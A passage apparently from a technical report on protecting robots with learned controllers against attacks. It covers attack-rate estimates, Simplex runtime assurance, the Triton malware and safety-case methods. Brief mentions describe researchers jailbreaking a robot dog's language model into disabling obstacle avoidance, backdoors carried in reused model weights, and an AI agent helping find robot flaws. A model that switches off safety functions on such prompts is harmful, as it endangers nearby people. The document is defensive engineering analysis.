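| *a* = 0.003 and *b* = 0.0426 | 500 |
| *a* = 0.004 and *b* = 0.03 | About 650 |
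| *a* = 0.0067 or more | No safety system is reliable enough |

If the estimates are roughly right, an engineer who ignores attacks would specify a safety system with less than a quarter of the risk reduction it needs. The last row matters even more because it marks the point beyond which attacks alone use up all the permitted risk. Better sensors and valves can't help then, so the designer has to make the safety system harder for attackers to reach.

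The required factor is very sensitive to small changes in *a*. If *b* stays at 0.0426, the required factor is 500 when *a* is 0.003, but no design is good enough once *a* reaches about 0.0046. Tantawy and colleagues say the method tolerates errors of about one in a thousand in the attack probabilities, but nobody can estimate an attack's probability that precisely from steps rated 0.1 and 0.5.

The assumed attack rate has a similar effect. If successful attacks on the control system happened once every 10 years instead of once every 100, the formula would require a factor of more than 20,000 instead of 500. Tantawy and colleagues acknowledge that attack probabilities are debatable and present the case as an illustration. They suggest estimating the rate of insider attacks from the number of employees with access and their working hours, but admit that nobody can accurately estimate the rate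 of outside attacks.

### How attackers differ from faults

The objection to this arithmetic is that attackers make choices. In a LOPA, an engineer can often take credit for people being near a machine only part of the time. If a worker is within the packing arm's reach for a tenth of the shift, a random fault has a one in ten chance of happening while they are there. An attacker who can see through the arm's camera can wait until the worker is within reach, so the engineer can't take the same credit for that attack.

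Attackers also adapt, so past attack rates may not predict next year's well. The rate can jump within days after somebody publishes a flaw. There are also few harmful cases to count. Chockalingam and colleagues cite one in Łódź, where an attack derailed four trams and injured 12 people, but a handful of such events is too few to estimate a failure rate. SESAME's report describes work by Dobaj, who combined SAHARA with FMVEA and concluded that the model should also cover how the attacker's capabilities and the system's resistance change over time.

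Perhaps the most damaging difference is that one attack can defeat several layers. Dobaj and colleagues describe a remote attack on a production car whose steering unit accepted commands from the parking assistant only at low speed. The attackers sent false speed information along with the steering commands, which let them steer the car at high speed even though the speed rule worked as designed.

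Cyber LOPA only partly deals with this, because it models the link between the two computers but treats every other layer, including the operators, as independent of both. Operators who see a false tank level on their screens won't step in, so their layer may fail every time instead of one time in ten.

The objection is valid for the frequency of outside attacks, and for independence wherever layers share a computer, a network or a display. It applies much less to the dike, which holds back the same amount of liquid whoever caused the overflow. Engineers can still multiply the failure probabilities of layers that the attacker can't reach, provided they have checked which layers those are.

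### Doing without an attack frequency

Analysts can estimate how likely a particular kind of attacker is to succeed, rather than guess how often attacks will happen. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a risk assessment that does this, based on the British code of practice PAS 11281. The likelihood of success depends on the attacker's capability level, and analysts prioritise attacks by the capability they require and the harm they could do. A robot maker could then claim, for example, that somebody with ordinary tools and a week on the factory network can't change the packing arm's speed limit. The maker can test that claim by giving a hired team the same tools and a week on the network. The test doesn't show how many such people want to attack the factory, which the owner may be better placed to estimate than the maker.

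A probability can also express an analyst's uncertainty rather than a frequency. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) describes a framework that assesses attackers' resources and expresses the uncertainties as probabilities. This is legitimate, but a probability based on an expert's judgement deserves less trust than a failure rate from thousands of worn bearings, even though the two look the same in a spreadsheet.

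Others rate exploitability, or how easily someone could use a flaw. Medical-device regulators also prefer this measure. *Risk Assessments Considering Safety, Security* (Hollerer, 2022) combines a flaw's published severity score with industrial security and safety levels and the attackers' skill and resources. The safety level helps because severity scores can leave out physical harm, as they did for the Vision 60 robot dog.

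An engineer can also assume that the attack succeeds and work out what happens next. Suppose an attacker takes over the reactor's control system and starts an overflow. If the dike fails with probability 0.01, the operators with probability 0.1, and the safety system with probability 0.002, the chance of a spill beyond the dike is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.002, or two in a million per attempt. If the attacker also deceives the operators, the chance rises to two in 100,000. If the attacker can disable the safety system too, only the dike is left, and the chance is one in 100.

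None of these figures depends on an attack rate, and the designer can use them together to see which layer is most worth protecting. However, an engineer who assumes that the attacker controls every part can't show that any machine is safe, so the team has to state which parts it assumes are compromised and justify leaving out the rest. For a learned controller, assuming that an attack will succeed is probably the best starting point, because researchers have misled such models many times and nobody knows how often others will try.

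A common scale may not be necessary. In a report on connected machines for the Finnish research centre VTT, Malm, Berger and colleagues note that safety and security specialists assess risk differently. They think the two groups need to cooperate especially when identifying and treating risks, and neither stage requires scoring attacks and faults on the same scale.

### Know-how ratings in 2026

Ratings of resources and know-how also assume that an attack that needs an expert today will still need one in a few years. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, argue that AI has already made this assumption obsolete for robots. They gave an AI agent called CAI the names of three consumer robots and no technical documents. Human operators guided the agent, which helped find 38 flaws, 30 of which the team rated high or critical.

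| Robot | Flaws | What an attacker could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | Full control of the robot's computer, and a server able to send commands to the 267 robots connected to it |
| Hypershell X powered exoskeleton | 12 | A Bluetooth connection that accepts commands without a login, with motor control among the available commands |
| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | Its movement and motors, possibly including the suction that holds it to the glass |

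The team tried to contact all three makers. Hypershell replied that it was not accepting vulnerability reports from outside researchers.

The team estimates that the AI-assisted tests took about 7 hours in total, compared with 33 hours for experts without the agent. These are not controlled measurements, and a separate human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about 5 hours. According to the paper's abstract, the flaws would once have taken months of specialised research to find, which is hard to reconcile with the 33-hour estimate.

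Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI and also sells protection for robots, so they have a commercial interest in the result. More importantly, the study doesn't test their claim that anyone with such tools could now do this. The team includes Mayoral-Vilches and Laflamme, who already had experience breaking into robots. Many of the flaws were basic ones, such as missing logins and a default administrator password, and a careful analyst would have rated the know-how needed to exploit them as low even before AI agents existed.

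The study is better evidence against the assumption that a robot is hard to attack because few people know how it works. The agent started with a product name and helped the team work through the radio links, phone apps and cloud services of three unrelated machines. A maker should no longer rate an attack as needing a lot of know-how just because the robot's inner workings are unpublished.

If an AI agent can supply some of the know-how, an attack's SAHARA security level goes up even if the robot hasn't changed. If more people attempt attacks because they are easier, the attack rate in Cyber LOPA also goes up, which is the input its developers found hardest to estimate. Threat criticality stays the same because the worker's injury doesn't depend on how much the attacker knew. A maker that rated an attack as expert-only in 2023 should rate it again, and shouldn't use either rating as a reason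 to leave out a safety function.

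## Safety functions that do not rely on the learned controller

A speed limit that works whatever the learned controller commands can protect the worker at the packing bench even if nobody knows how likely an attack is. Engineers put such limits on dangerous machines long before any had learned controllers, and they build each limit so that the controller cannot change it.

### Limits outside the controller

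Physical limits are the hardest safety functions to attack because nobody can alter them over a network. An arm with weak motors cannot push hard, whatever commands it receives. A clutch that slips above a set torque caps the force at a joint, and a steel end stop keeps the joint from turning towards a worker. But physical limits are inflexible, and an arm too weak to crush a hand is too weak for many useful jobs.

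If the packing arm's red stop button is hard-wired, pressing it opens an electrical circuit directly, without relying on software. Somebody still has to notice the danger and reach the button in time. A safety-rated monitor works automatically. It measures a joint's speed or position, typically with two sensors, and stops the arm if a reading passes the limit or the sensors disagree.

An interlock prevents two conditions from occurring together. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a lift that cannot open its doors while moving or move while its doors are open. On a fenced robot, an interlock can cut the power when someone opens the gate.

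| Safety function | What it limits | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak motor, slipping clutch or end stop | Force or reach | Someone with tools at the machine |
| Hard-wired emergency stop | Power to the drives | Someone with access to the wiring |
| Safety-rated speed or position monitor | Speed or reach | Anyone who can change its program, settings or sensor readings |
| Interlock | Dangerous combinations, such as an open gate and a moving arm | Someone who tampers with the switch, or with the program if the interlock is software |

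### How the Simplex architecture works

Fixed limits are crude. If the packing arm always moved slowly enough to be harmless, it would pack fewer bottles. With runtime assurance, a simpler, checked component watches the complex controller and limits or replaces its commands only when it has to. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which has a complex controller, a backup controller that engineers have checked, and a decision module that chooses between them. In each control cycle:

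1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts where that command would take the machine by the next cycle.
3. It checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe from there.
4. If so, it passes the command to the motors. If not, it sends the backup's command instead.

On the packing arm, the backup might simply brake.

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented Simplex, which was originally meant to let factories and armed forces upgrade software without shutting down, rather than to provide security. The usual safeguard was to run the same program on several computers and use the majority's output. An upgrade therefore had no effect until most of the computers ran it, and by then any new error could also affect the output. Simplex could tolerate errors in a new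 version because a trusted version was ready to take over.

Learned controllers pose a similar problem because engineers want to use them but cannot verify them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex partly because realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified. The backup and the decision module do not get harder to check as the learned controller grows, and engineers do not have to check them again when they retrain that controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers who use runtime assurance still need some confidence in the main controller.

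### Switching in time

A machine can be within all its limits and already be unable to avoid breaking one. For example, a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not hit it yet, but cannot brake in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore defines recoverable states as those from which the backup can keep the machine within its limits from then on. The decision module has to switch to the backup while the machine is still in a recoverable state.

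For a car heading straight for a wall, let *d* be the distance, *v* the speed and *a* the strongest braking available. The car is recoverable if:

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

Hobbs and colleagues work through this case for a car that can brake or accelerate at 1 metre per second squared (*a* = 1). Suppose the car is 2 metres from the wall and travelling at 1.9 metres per second. The highest recoverable speed at that distance is 2 metres per second, so the car is still safe. The complex controller commands full acceleration for the next 0.1 seconds, which would bring the car to 2.0 metres per second at 1.805 metres from the wall, where the highest recoverable speed is only 1.9. The decision module rejects the command and brakes. After 0.1 seconds of braking, the car is travelling at 1.8 metres per second, below the new limit of about 1.9.

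The proof that the car never hits the wall is short. The car starts in a recoverable state. The decision module accepts a command from the complex controller only if the next state is also recoverable, and whenever it rejects one, the backup keeps the car recoverable. Every later state is therefore recoverable, whatever commands the complex controller sends.

Brakes take time to respond. If the delay is *t*, a car travelling at speed *v* and braking with deceleration *a* needs at least *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a more general way to add a margin. The engineer works out how far the machine's state could change in one control step and shrinks the recoverable region by that amount. The decision module then switches to the backup controller as soon as the machine leaves the smaller region.

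The braking figure is also uncertain for a robot that picks things up. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a camera image can show an object's shape but not its mass or friction. An arm takes longer to stop when it is carrying a full crate than an empty one, so the engineer has to assume the heaviest load or measure the actual one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) likewise concludes that a safe switching rule depends on how well engineers can describe the states from which the backup can recover.

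For a complicated machine, calculating the whole region in advance may be impractical. The decision module can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre in every cycle and check that it ends somewhere known to be safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that with such checks, even the backup does not need to be verified in advance. If the backup fails to find a new safe plan, the machine can follow the last one that passed. In a case study on modelled groups of F-16 aircraft, the architecture prevented collisions although the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

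Some systems adjust the complex controller's command, *u*des, rather than switch to a backup. They choose the safe command *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*des‖². The packing arm would then slow down smoothly near its limit instead of braking hard, but the calculation is more complex and generally needs more computing power.

### An aircraft that takes over from its pilot

The US Air Force uses runtime assurance on the F-16, with the human pilot in the role of the unverified complex controller. It began fitting the aircraft with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

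The system predicts the path of the recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain map. Its designers also had to make sure that it did not act too early. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if waiting another 1.5 seconds would have left too little room to pull up. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time.

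Hobbs and colleagues report that "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ranked above preventing collisions in the requirements. The pilot can switch the system off, and it does not act if a supporting subsystem has failed. These rules work well for accidents, and the off switch helped to win the pilots' trust. On a robot under attack, either rule could become a weakness, because an attacker could disable the safeguard by reaching the off switch through software or faking a sensor failure. Robey and colleagues showed this problem on the Go2 robot dog when they got its language model to switch off obstacle avoidance.

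### The aviation standard

The standards body ASTM turned the idea into F3269, a standard written mainly for unmanned aircraft. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards, including machine learning. Engineers at Collins Aerospace had already applied the first edition to a learned component in *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020).

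F3269 renames the parts of Simplex. It calls the untrusted controller the complex function and the backup a recovery function, and a safety monitor controls the switch between them. The standard adds an input manager, which checks incoming data before the monitor uses it, for example by comparing independent measurements with the aircraft's known behavior.

The standard uses two sets of limits. Crossing the outer set, the predefined bounds, counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The monitor acts at an inner threshold, which leaves time for recovery before the system reaches those bounds. A safe state is "a condition where the Larger System is within acceptable limits". For an aircraft, this can be level flight.

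*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the working group's view that, in every situation where the complex function may operate, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer has to add it or forbid operation in that situation. The monitor, switch and recovery functions are simpler than the complex function, but they must meet the assurance level it would have needed.

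The ASTM standard does not cover hardware and software integration, and it lets designers distribute the functions across modules as they wish. This is reasonable for accidental faults, which a separate safety assessment should cover. But it leaves a large gap in protection against attacks, because a designer could run both the complex function and the monitor on the same computer, which an attacker could then take over.

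### Facing a hostile controller

The proof for the car makes no assumption about the complex controller, so it holds even if that controller is faulty or hostile. It does make three assumptions that an attacker can target: that the decision module receives the car's true position and speed, that it runs the rule the engineers wrote, and that it can get the backup's command to the brakes.

*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) presents the Secure System Simplex Architecture, which is designed to protect the backup controller and decision module from attackers. The researchers tested it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motorised cart keeps upright. An ordinary Linux computer ran the complex controller. The backup and the decision module ran on a separate programmable chip, which received the sensor readings first and had final control over every motor command. Even an attacker with full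 administrator rights on the computer could neither falsify the readings that the chip used nor bypass its decision.

The team also used the chip to look for intrusions by timing the complex controller. A normal cycle took 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds, and the chip allowed 4.6 to 5.7. The researchers imitated malware by adding extra arithmetic to the control program, and the chip could detect the change within 5.7 microseconds. In a second test, they sent the strongest command that would topple the rod and let the decision module watch only the pendulum itself. It detected the intrusion after five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds. (The paper's table gives 10 milliseconds, but five cycles at 50 per second take 100.)

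The timing check is less useful for learned controllers than these figures suggest, because a printed patch or a backdoor can change the numbers a model calculates without changing how long the calculation takes. The separate chip is more valuable because it limits the effect of a bad command, whatever caused it. The evidence for the whole design comes from one small laboratory device and imitation malware.

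Mohan and colleagues assume that trusted engineers carry out updates in person, and that nobody can reprogram the chip while it is running. Many robots now receive updates over the internet. Their makers can still use the design if they send frequent updates only to the learned controller and require a stricter procedure, such as setting a physical switch on the robot, to change the safety logic. If one update server can replace both, whoever controls the server can replace the controller and remove the safety logic that limits it.

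False sensor data can defeat a safety function that is running correctly, as in the car attack that Dobaj and colleagues describe. Wiring the packing arm's joint sensors directly to the speed monitor would keep an attacker on the host computer from falsifying their readings, but it would not stop someone at the bench from deceiving the laser scanner. F3269's consistency checks help if the attacker can falsify only some of the measurements. If all of them arrive through one compromised network, a consistent set of false readings could pass the checks.

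The designer must also decide whether the complex controller ever gets control back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that returns control to a neural network after the backup has taken over, and retrains the network to make fewer unsafe choices. The design was applied to a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. This is a sensible way to deal with mistakes, but retraining doesn't remove an intruder from the computer. If an attack might have caused the takeover, it is safer to leave the backup in control until a person has investigated.

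*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) tested shields, another form of runtime assurance, against attacks on learned controllers. The researchers searched for disturbances that put a controller into situations it should have been able to handle but couldn't. They then built shields against these disturbances and reported that the shields worked on tasks including F-16 navigation and humanoid robot movement. Their method needs no model of the controller or its surroundings, which helps when a robot's physics is hard to describe. But a shield built without such a model lacks a proof like the car's. The attacks also disturbed only the situation the controller faced, not the shield itself.

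### Triton

In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware to gain complete remote control of the dedicated safety controllers at a petrochemical plant, which Hart Energy identifies as the Petro Rabigh complex in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex model, were there to shut the plant down in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how the attackers moved from the plant's office network through its industrial network to reach them.

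The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the attackers wanted the safety system to stop protecting the plant while appearing to work normally. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down twice. According to the FBI, bugs in the malware were responsible, and investigators found the malware because the plant had shut down.

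*TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report on Triton by the industrial security company Dragos, which calls the malware TRISIS, says that someone had left the controller's physical key switch in the position that allows programming. With the switch in the normal running position, the attackers could not have made arbitrary changes to the program. The Triconex controller also has three processors that vote on every output. Voting protects against a fault in one processor, but all three run the same program, so it is little help once somebody can replace that program.

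Dragos cautions against overstating the breach, because the attackers would also have needed detailed knowledge of the plant and a way past its other physical protections to cause an explosion or a similar disaster. A safety controller that fails safe only stops production, as happened here. Triton is strong evidence against a safety case that assumes attackers cannot reach the safety system, though only weak evidence that they can easily use one to cause harm. The same applies to the programmable safety controller on a robot arm, which is more like a Triconex than a steel end stop.

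Most of the remedies are simple. The FBI recommends isolated networks for safety systems, locked cabinets, and an alarm whenever a controller's key is in the programming position. Plants often connect safety and process controllers to the same network because this saves money and makes the safety sensors' data available to operators. A one-way link can deliver that data without giving anyone access to the safety network. Schneider Electric released a corrected version in June 2018, but the FBI reported in 2022 that older versions were still in use.

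### When stopping is dangerous

How well a backup controller protects a robot depends on the safe state it can reach. Hobbs and colleagues note that ground vehicles can often stop somewhere safe, whereas a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup might fly it in a circle. A hovering drone falls if its motors stop, so its backup has to keep it stable and find somewhere to land before the battery runs out.

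Cutting the power to a walking humanoid makes it collapse, perhaps onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Even with the power on, a robot that stops in mid-step may be unable to balance. A simple model of walking treats the robot's mass as a single point at height *h*, moving forward at speed *v*. To come to rest, the robot has to put a foot about *v*√(*h*/*g*) ahead of that point, where *g* is gravitational acceleration. For a height of 0.9 metres and a speed of 0.5 metres per second, that is 15 centimetres. If a child is sitting there, the robot needs another way to avoid falling.

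A humanoid's backup controller has to choose a foothold, keep the robot balanced and control many joints at once. Engineers have applied runtime assurance to two-legged walking, so this is possible. But the safety case must cover far more trusted software than it would for a brake, and more sensors that an attacker could deceive.

Stopping a surgical tool inside a patient may not be safe, because the patient's breathing can still move tissue against it. Withdrawing the tool automatically could cut tissue on the way out. Hobbs and colleagues describe interlock monitors that block a recovery manoeuvre when a robot is physically connected to something that a sudden movement could damage. For a surgical robot, the safe response may depend on where the tool is and what it is holding.

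Attackers can also exploit a stop even when stopping is safe. Dragos considers an unnecessary shutdown both easier to cause and more likely than physical destruction. False stops can also make people disable the safety system. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the collision system off. If an attacker keeps halting the packing arm, a frustrated supervisor may bypass the scanner, which removes a safety function without the attacker gaining access to it.

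### Harm within the limits

A robot can cause harm while staying within its speed and force limits, because they restrict how it moves but not the effects of its movements. If the packing arm presses on a plastic bottle with 50 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres, the pressure is 5 newtons per square centimetre. Through a knife tip with an area of one square millimetre, the same force produces a thousand times that pressure, but the force sensor gives the same reading. A care robot could injure someone just by letting go, and the robots that Sun and colleagues asked to put a pressurised can on a burner could create a hazard without moving fast or pushing hard.

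Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that Simplex protects only against conditions that engineers have identified as unsafe in advance. Their example is Stuxnet, malware that damaged industrial equipment by changing the speed of its motors. The motors normally ran at 807 to 1,210 hertz, and Stuxnet drove them up to 1,410 hertz and then down to 2 hertz. A decision module that did not monitor the frequency would have let those commands through.

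Engineers could easily add a frequency limit, because a simple sensor can measure frequency. A rule against putting pressurised cans on burners is much harder to enforce. The decision module would have to recognise the can, probably with a camera and another learned model, which an attacker might be able to mislead in the same way as the first. Designers can often limit what the robot can hold or reach instead. They can give the packing arm a gripper that fits only bottles, keep knives off the bench and set an end stop so that the arm cannot reach anything hot. These measures work well at a packing bench but much less well in a home, where people want a robot that can pick up almost anything.

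## Assurance cases that include an attacker

Grippers, end stops and speed limits support a safety case only if the case explains why an attacker can't bypass them. Safety engineers have traditionally left this out. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, describe the usual assumptions that accidents result from random, unintentional failures and that whoever operates the machine means well. Researchers have proposed several ways to include attackers in the argument, and others have published ready-made arguments for learned components. They differ widely in how far they consider tampering with a component.

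### Security inside the safety case

The packing arm's maker could keep one safety case and treat attacks as additional causes of the hazards the case already covers. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) discusses how security might affect an existing case. The top claim would still be that the arm does not injure the worker. The maker would add "somebody raises the speed limit over the network" to the ways the claim could fail, and argue either that nobody can do this or that the arm stays safe if they do.

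When an assurance case includes an attacker, the top claim stays the same, but Netkachova and Bloomfield found in *Security Informed Safety* that a significant portion of the case has to change. Engineers have to justify the supply chain, because someone could tamper with a part before it arrives. They have to allow for attackers becoming more capable, which may shorten how long installed equipment can stay in service. They also have to recheck that the safety barriers work and are independent, since one intrusion could defeat several of them.

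This arrangement keeps the argument focused on injury and avoids duplicated work. Customers don't want to "pay twice for assurance", as Netkachova and Bloomfield put it. The UK's National Protective Security Authority supports the approach, and its *Security informed safety* guidance calls a safety case incomplete if it does not consider security.

One disadvantage is that the case leaves out harm unrelated to safety. Stealing the arm's camera footage injures nobody, so the case includes the theft only if it helps with a later attack. Johnson and Kelly also worry that engineers will oversimplify security because safety often takes precedence on such projects. A specialist in only one of the two fields may then be overconfident in the argument.

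The approach's slogan, "if it's not secure, it's not safe", is too strong for some components. A blog post from Imperial College London mentions an opposing view, that designers can use insecure components safely by constraining their effects. The Simplex proof supports this for the controller, but whatever enforces the constraint must still be secure. The packing arm's speed limit must therefore be secure, even if its learned controller need not be.

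### One combined case

A combined case has a top claim that covers both properties, for example that the arm is acceptably safe and secure. Its main advantage is that the same people see both sides of a conflict. If they disagree about whether the emergency stop should need a password, they have to settle it before they can finish the argument. They can also use the same evidence for both safety and security. Netkachova and Bloomfield give the example of static analysis, in which a program examines code for errors without running it.

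Johnson and Kelly give several reasons why no combined method has caught on. Harm has a fairly clear meaning in safety, but in security it depends on whose interests are at stake. Joint workshops take time and need people from both fields, and security teams are often small. A single measure of risk hides how uncertain the security estimates are. Several major security patches may also arrive in the time it takes to repeat the analysis.

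Secrecy is harder to deal with. Regulators want a transparent safety argument, but Johnson and Kelly point out that such an argument also gives attackers "a clear blueprint of system weaknesses". A combined safety and security case would describe the security weaknesses in more detail, so the maker would have to restrict who could read it or give some readers an edited version.

### Two cases kept in step

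In the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF), Johnson and Kelly use synchronisation points between the safety and security teams, as in co-analysis, to connect two separate arguments. To give both arguments the same structure, they adapted a set of software-safety principles to security. The security team has to:

- define security requirements that address the software's contribution to the system's vulnerabilities
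- preserve the intent of those requirements when breaking them into smaller ones
- show that the software meets them
- find and mitigate vulnerabilities that the software's behaviour introduces
- establish a level of confidence that matches the software's contribution to risk

The teams also link their records. For the packing arm, they would link the security team's record of a weak password on the speed-limit settings to the safety team's hazard entry for the arm moving fast beside the worker. If the security team updates its record because the password has leaked, the safety team has to reassess the hazard. The framework also includes steps to restrict what the teams share, which helps keep sensitive information secret.

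This lets specialists work at different speeds and spares them from learning a combined method. However, it depends on the links being complete. If nobody has linked the password to the hazard, the safety team may never hear about the leak. Each team may also assume that the other has dealt with a compromised controller. In slides on co-assurance, Johnson (2021) lists open problems that include models diverging over time and poor treatment of attackers' intent.

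Johnson and Kelly want the two teams' work to produce an integrated argument in the end, so their approach differs less from a combined case than it first appears. Johnson's doctoral thesis, also from 2021, adds an explicit argument about the risks that arise when safety and security interact. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) uses the framework to structure a co-assurance case.

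There is little practical experience to guide a choice between the three arrangements. Johnson and Kelly's paper contains no case study of their framework. In November 2025, the UK government's *Cyber Security Advisory* reported that there had been no model examples of how to integrate safety and human-factors work with Secure by Design, an approach that builds in security from the start. A small robot maker would probably find it easiest to add attacks to its safety case, while a large one with its own security department has more reason to keep separate safety and security cases. Neither Johnson and Kelly nor Netkachova and Bloomfield discuss learned components, so makers of either size need another method for the part of the argument that covers them.

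### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building a safety case for a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method's six stages using a car's stop-sign detector as an example.

| Stage | What the developers have to justify | How far this covers attackers |
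|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The detector's safety requirements, given the hazards of the whole car | Only if the earlier hazard analysis included attacks |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness | The example covers weather, light, and hidden or damaged signs |
| 3. Data | Relevant, accurate, balanced and complete data | Labelling mistakes and gaps, but not tampering |
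| 4. Learning | The choice of model and the way they train it | Whether a reused model is suitable, but not whether someone has altered it |
| 5. Verification | That the model meets its requirements on new data | Deliberately difficult tests, gathered with "an adversarial mindset" |
| 6. Deployment | That the model still meets them on the real hardware and in use | Departures from the developers' assumptions, whatever the cause |

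The detector has to find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of video frames within 80 metres of the sign. The target allows some misses because the car sees each sign in many frames. If misses were independent, the chance of missing a sign in three given frames would be 1 in 8,000. But successive frames look alike, so misses probably cluster even in normal use, and a patch stuck on the sign could affect every frame. A detector could meet the 95% target in testing and still miss a sign that an attacker has tampered with.

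At the data stage, the developers train their labellers and check a random sample of the labels. This should catch careless work, but it could easily miss a small number of poisoned examples. The developers also keep a log of how they collected and processed the data, which might help an investigator later.

The developers make a larger assumption at the learning stage. To save time, they start with the weights of a model from an autonomous truck, reasoning that the driving scenes are similar. They don't ask who has had access to those weights, so a backdoor in the truck's model might carry over to the car's. They also choose YOLO, a widely used object detector, because of its record in similar applications. In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) had analysed YOLO's code and found several errors, including missing checks that could let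 it load incorrect but plausible weights. They did not show that an attacker could exploit the errors. Still, a detector's record elsewhere is weak evidence that the copy in this car is intact.

In the verification stage, the "adversarial mindset" means testing under difficult conditions, such as fog, low light and partly hidden signs, rather than against an attacker. The testers also keep their test data separate from the development data, which makes the results more trustworthy but would probably not reveal a backdoor.

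At deployment, the developers repeat the tests on the car's own computer and set up monitors to detect conditions they did not plan for. A monitor might detect an attack that makes the detector perform badly, if the attacker can't alter the monitor too.

Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS has to be combined with guidance on the wider system. The University of York also publishes guidance on security, which recommends the code of practice PAS 11281. A maker that followed only the six stages of AMLAS would have an argument that holds if nobody has tampered with the data and the model in the car is the one the developers tested. AMLAS also concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and on traditional models rather than generative ones. It is therefore an imperfect fit for vision-language-action models, which usually build on a language model.

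### The Adelard templates

Adelard, a British safety consultancy, wrote argument templates for autonomous systems with learned components (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021). It prepared them for Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor and changes to the system over time. Users have to adapt them to their own machine and explain their reasoning.

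The monitor template is the most useful for a compromised learned component. It has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, along with recovery actions. The behaviour guard, like the decision module in Simplex, can catch a dangerous command whatever caused it. The template also requires a justification that the guards are sufficient together, and an assessor can then ask whether one intrusion could disable all of them.

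Bloomfield and colleagues include vulnerabilities among the sources of doubt that a team should look for, so their method can cover attackers. Their three short examples of doubt are an incomplete case, personal bias and insufficient testing. Whether a team lists "someone has altered the training data" will depend on who takes part. To test the templates, Adelard held two workshops at which defence officials and outside experts looked for reasons to doubt them.

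An earlier project led by Adelard gave more direct advice on security. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* recommends a hazard analysis that includes security, and another review whenever new threats or vulnerabilities are found. It also recommends using different kinds of component to reduce the trust placed in any one learned model, but warns that extra components can give attackers more to attack. In 2020, the project team described safety cases that included security as "still novel".

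### Rejecting dangerous instructions

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents two patterns for vision-language-action models that drive cars. A pattern is a reusable outline for part of a safety argument. Developers use one pattern to argue that the model rejects dangerous instructions, and the other to argue that it accepts safe ones. The team applied both to SimLingo, a model that drives a simulated car using camera images and written instructions. They worked out which instructions would be dangerous in each of nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection.

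The rejection pattern covers some attackers, although it doesn't mention them. A passenger who tells the car to reverse into pedestrians may be malicious or careless, and the car should refuse in either case. But the argument depends on an intact model, because the model that drives the car also has to recognise the danger. Someone who altered its weights could affect both its driving and its ability to recognise danger. An attacker who misled it through the camera might make a dangerous instruction look safe.

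SimLingo's safety case also applies only to a simulator in which other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Random behaviour can cause accidents, but it poorly represents a pedestrian who deliberately holds up a printed patch as the car approaches. The researchers plan to extend their patterns to adversarial instructions in later work.

### An estimator that allows for a false sensor

In *Towards Assurance Cases for Resilient Control Systems* (2014), Weimer, Sokolsky and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania built a detailed assurance case that included an attacker from the start. They worked on the LandShark, an electric unmanned ground vehicle whose cruise control has to hold a set speed even if someone is interfering with the vehicle. The case covers the component that estimates the speed from three sensors. The estimator is not a learned model, but a learned controller would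 also depend on inputs like these.

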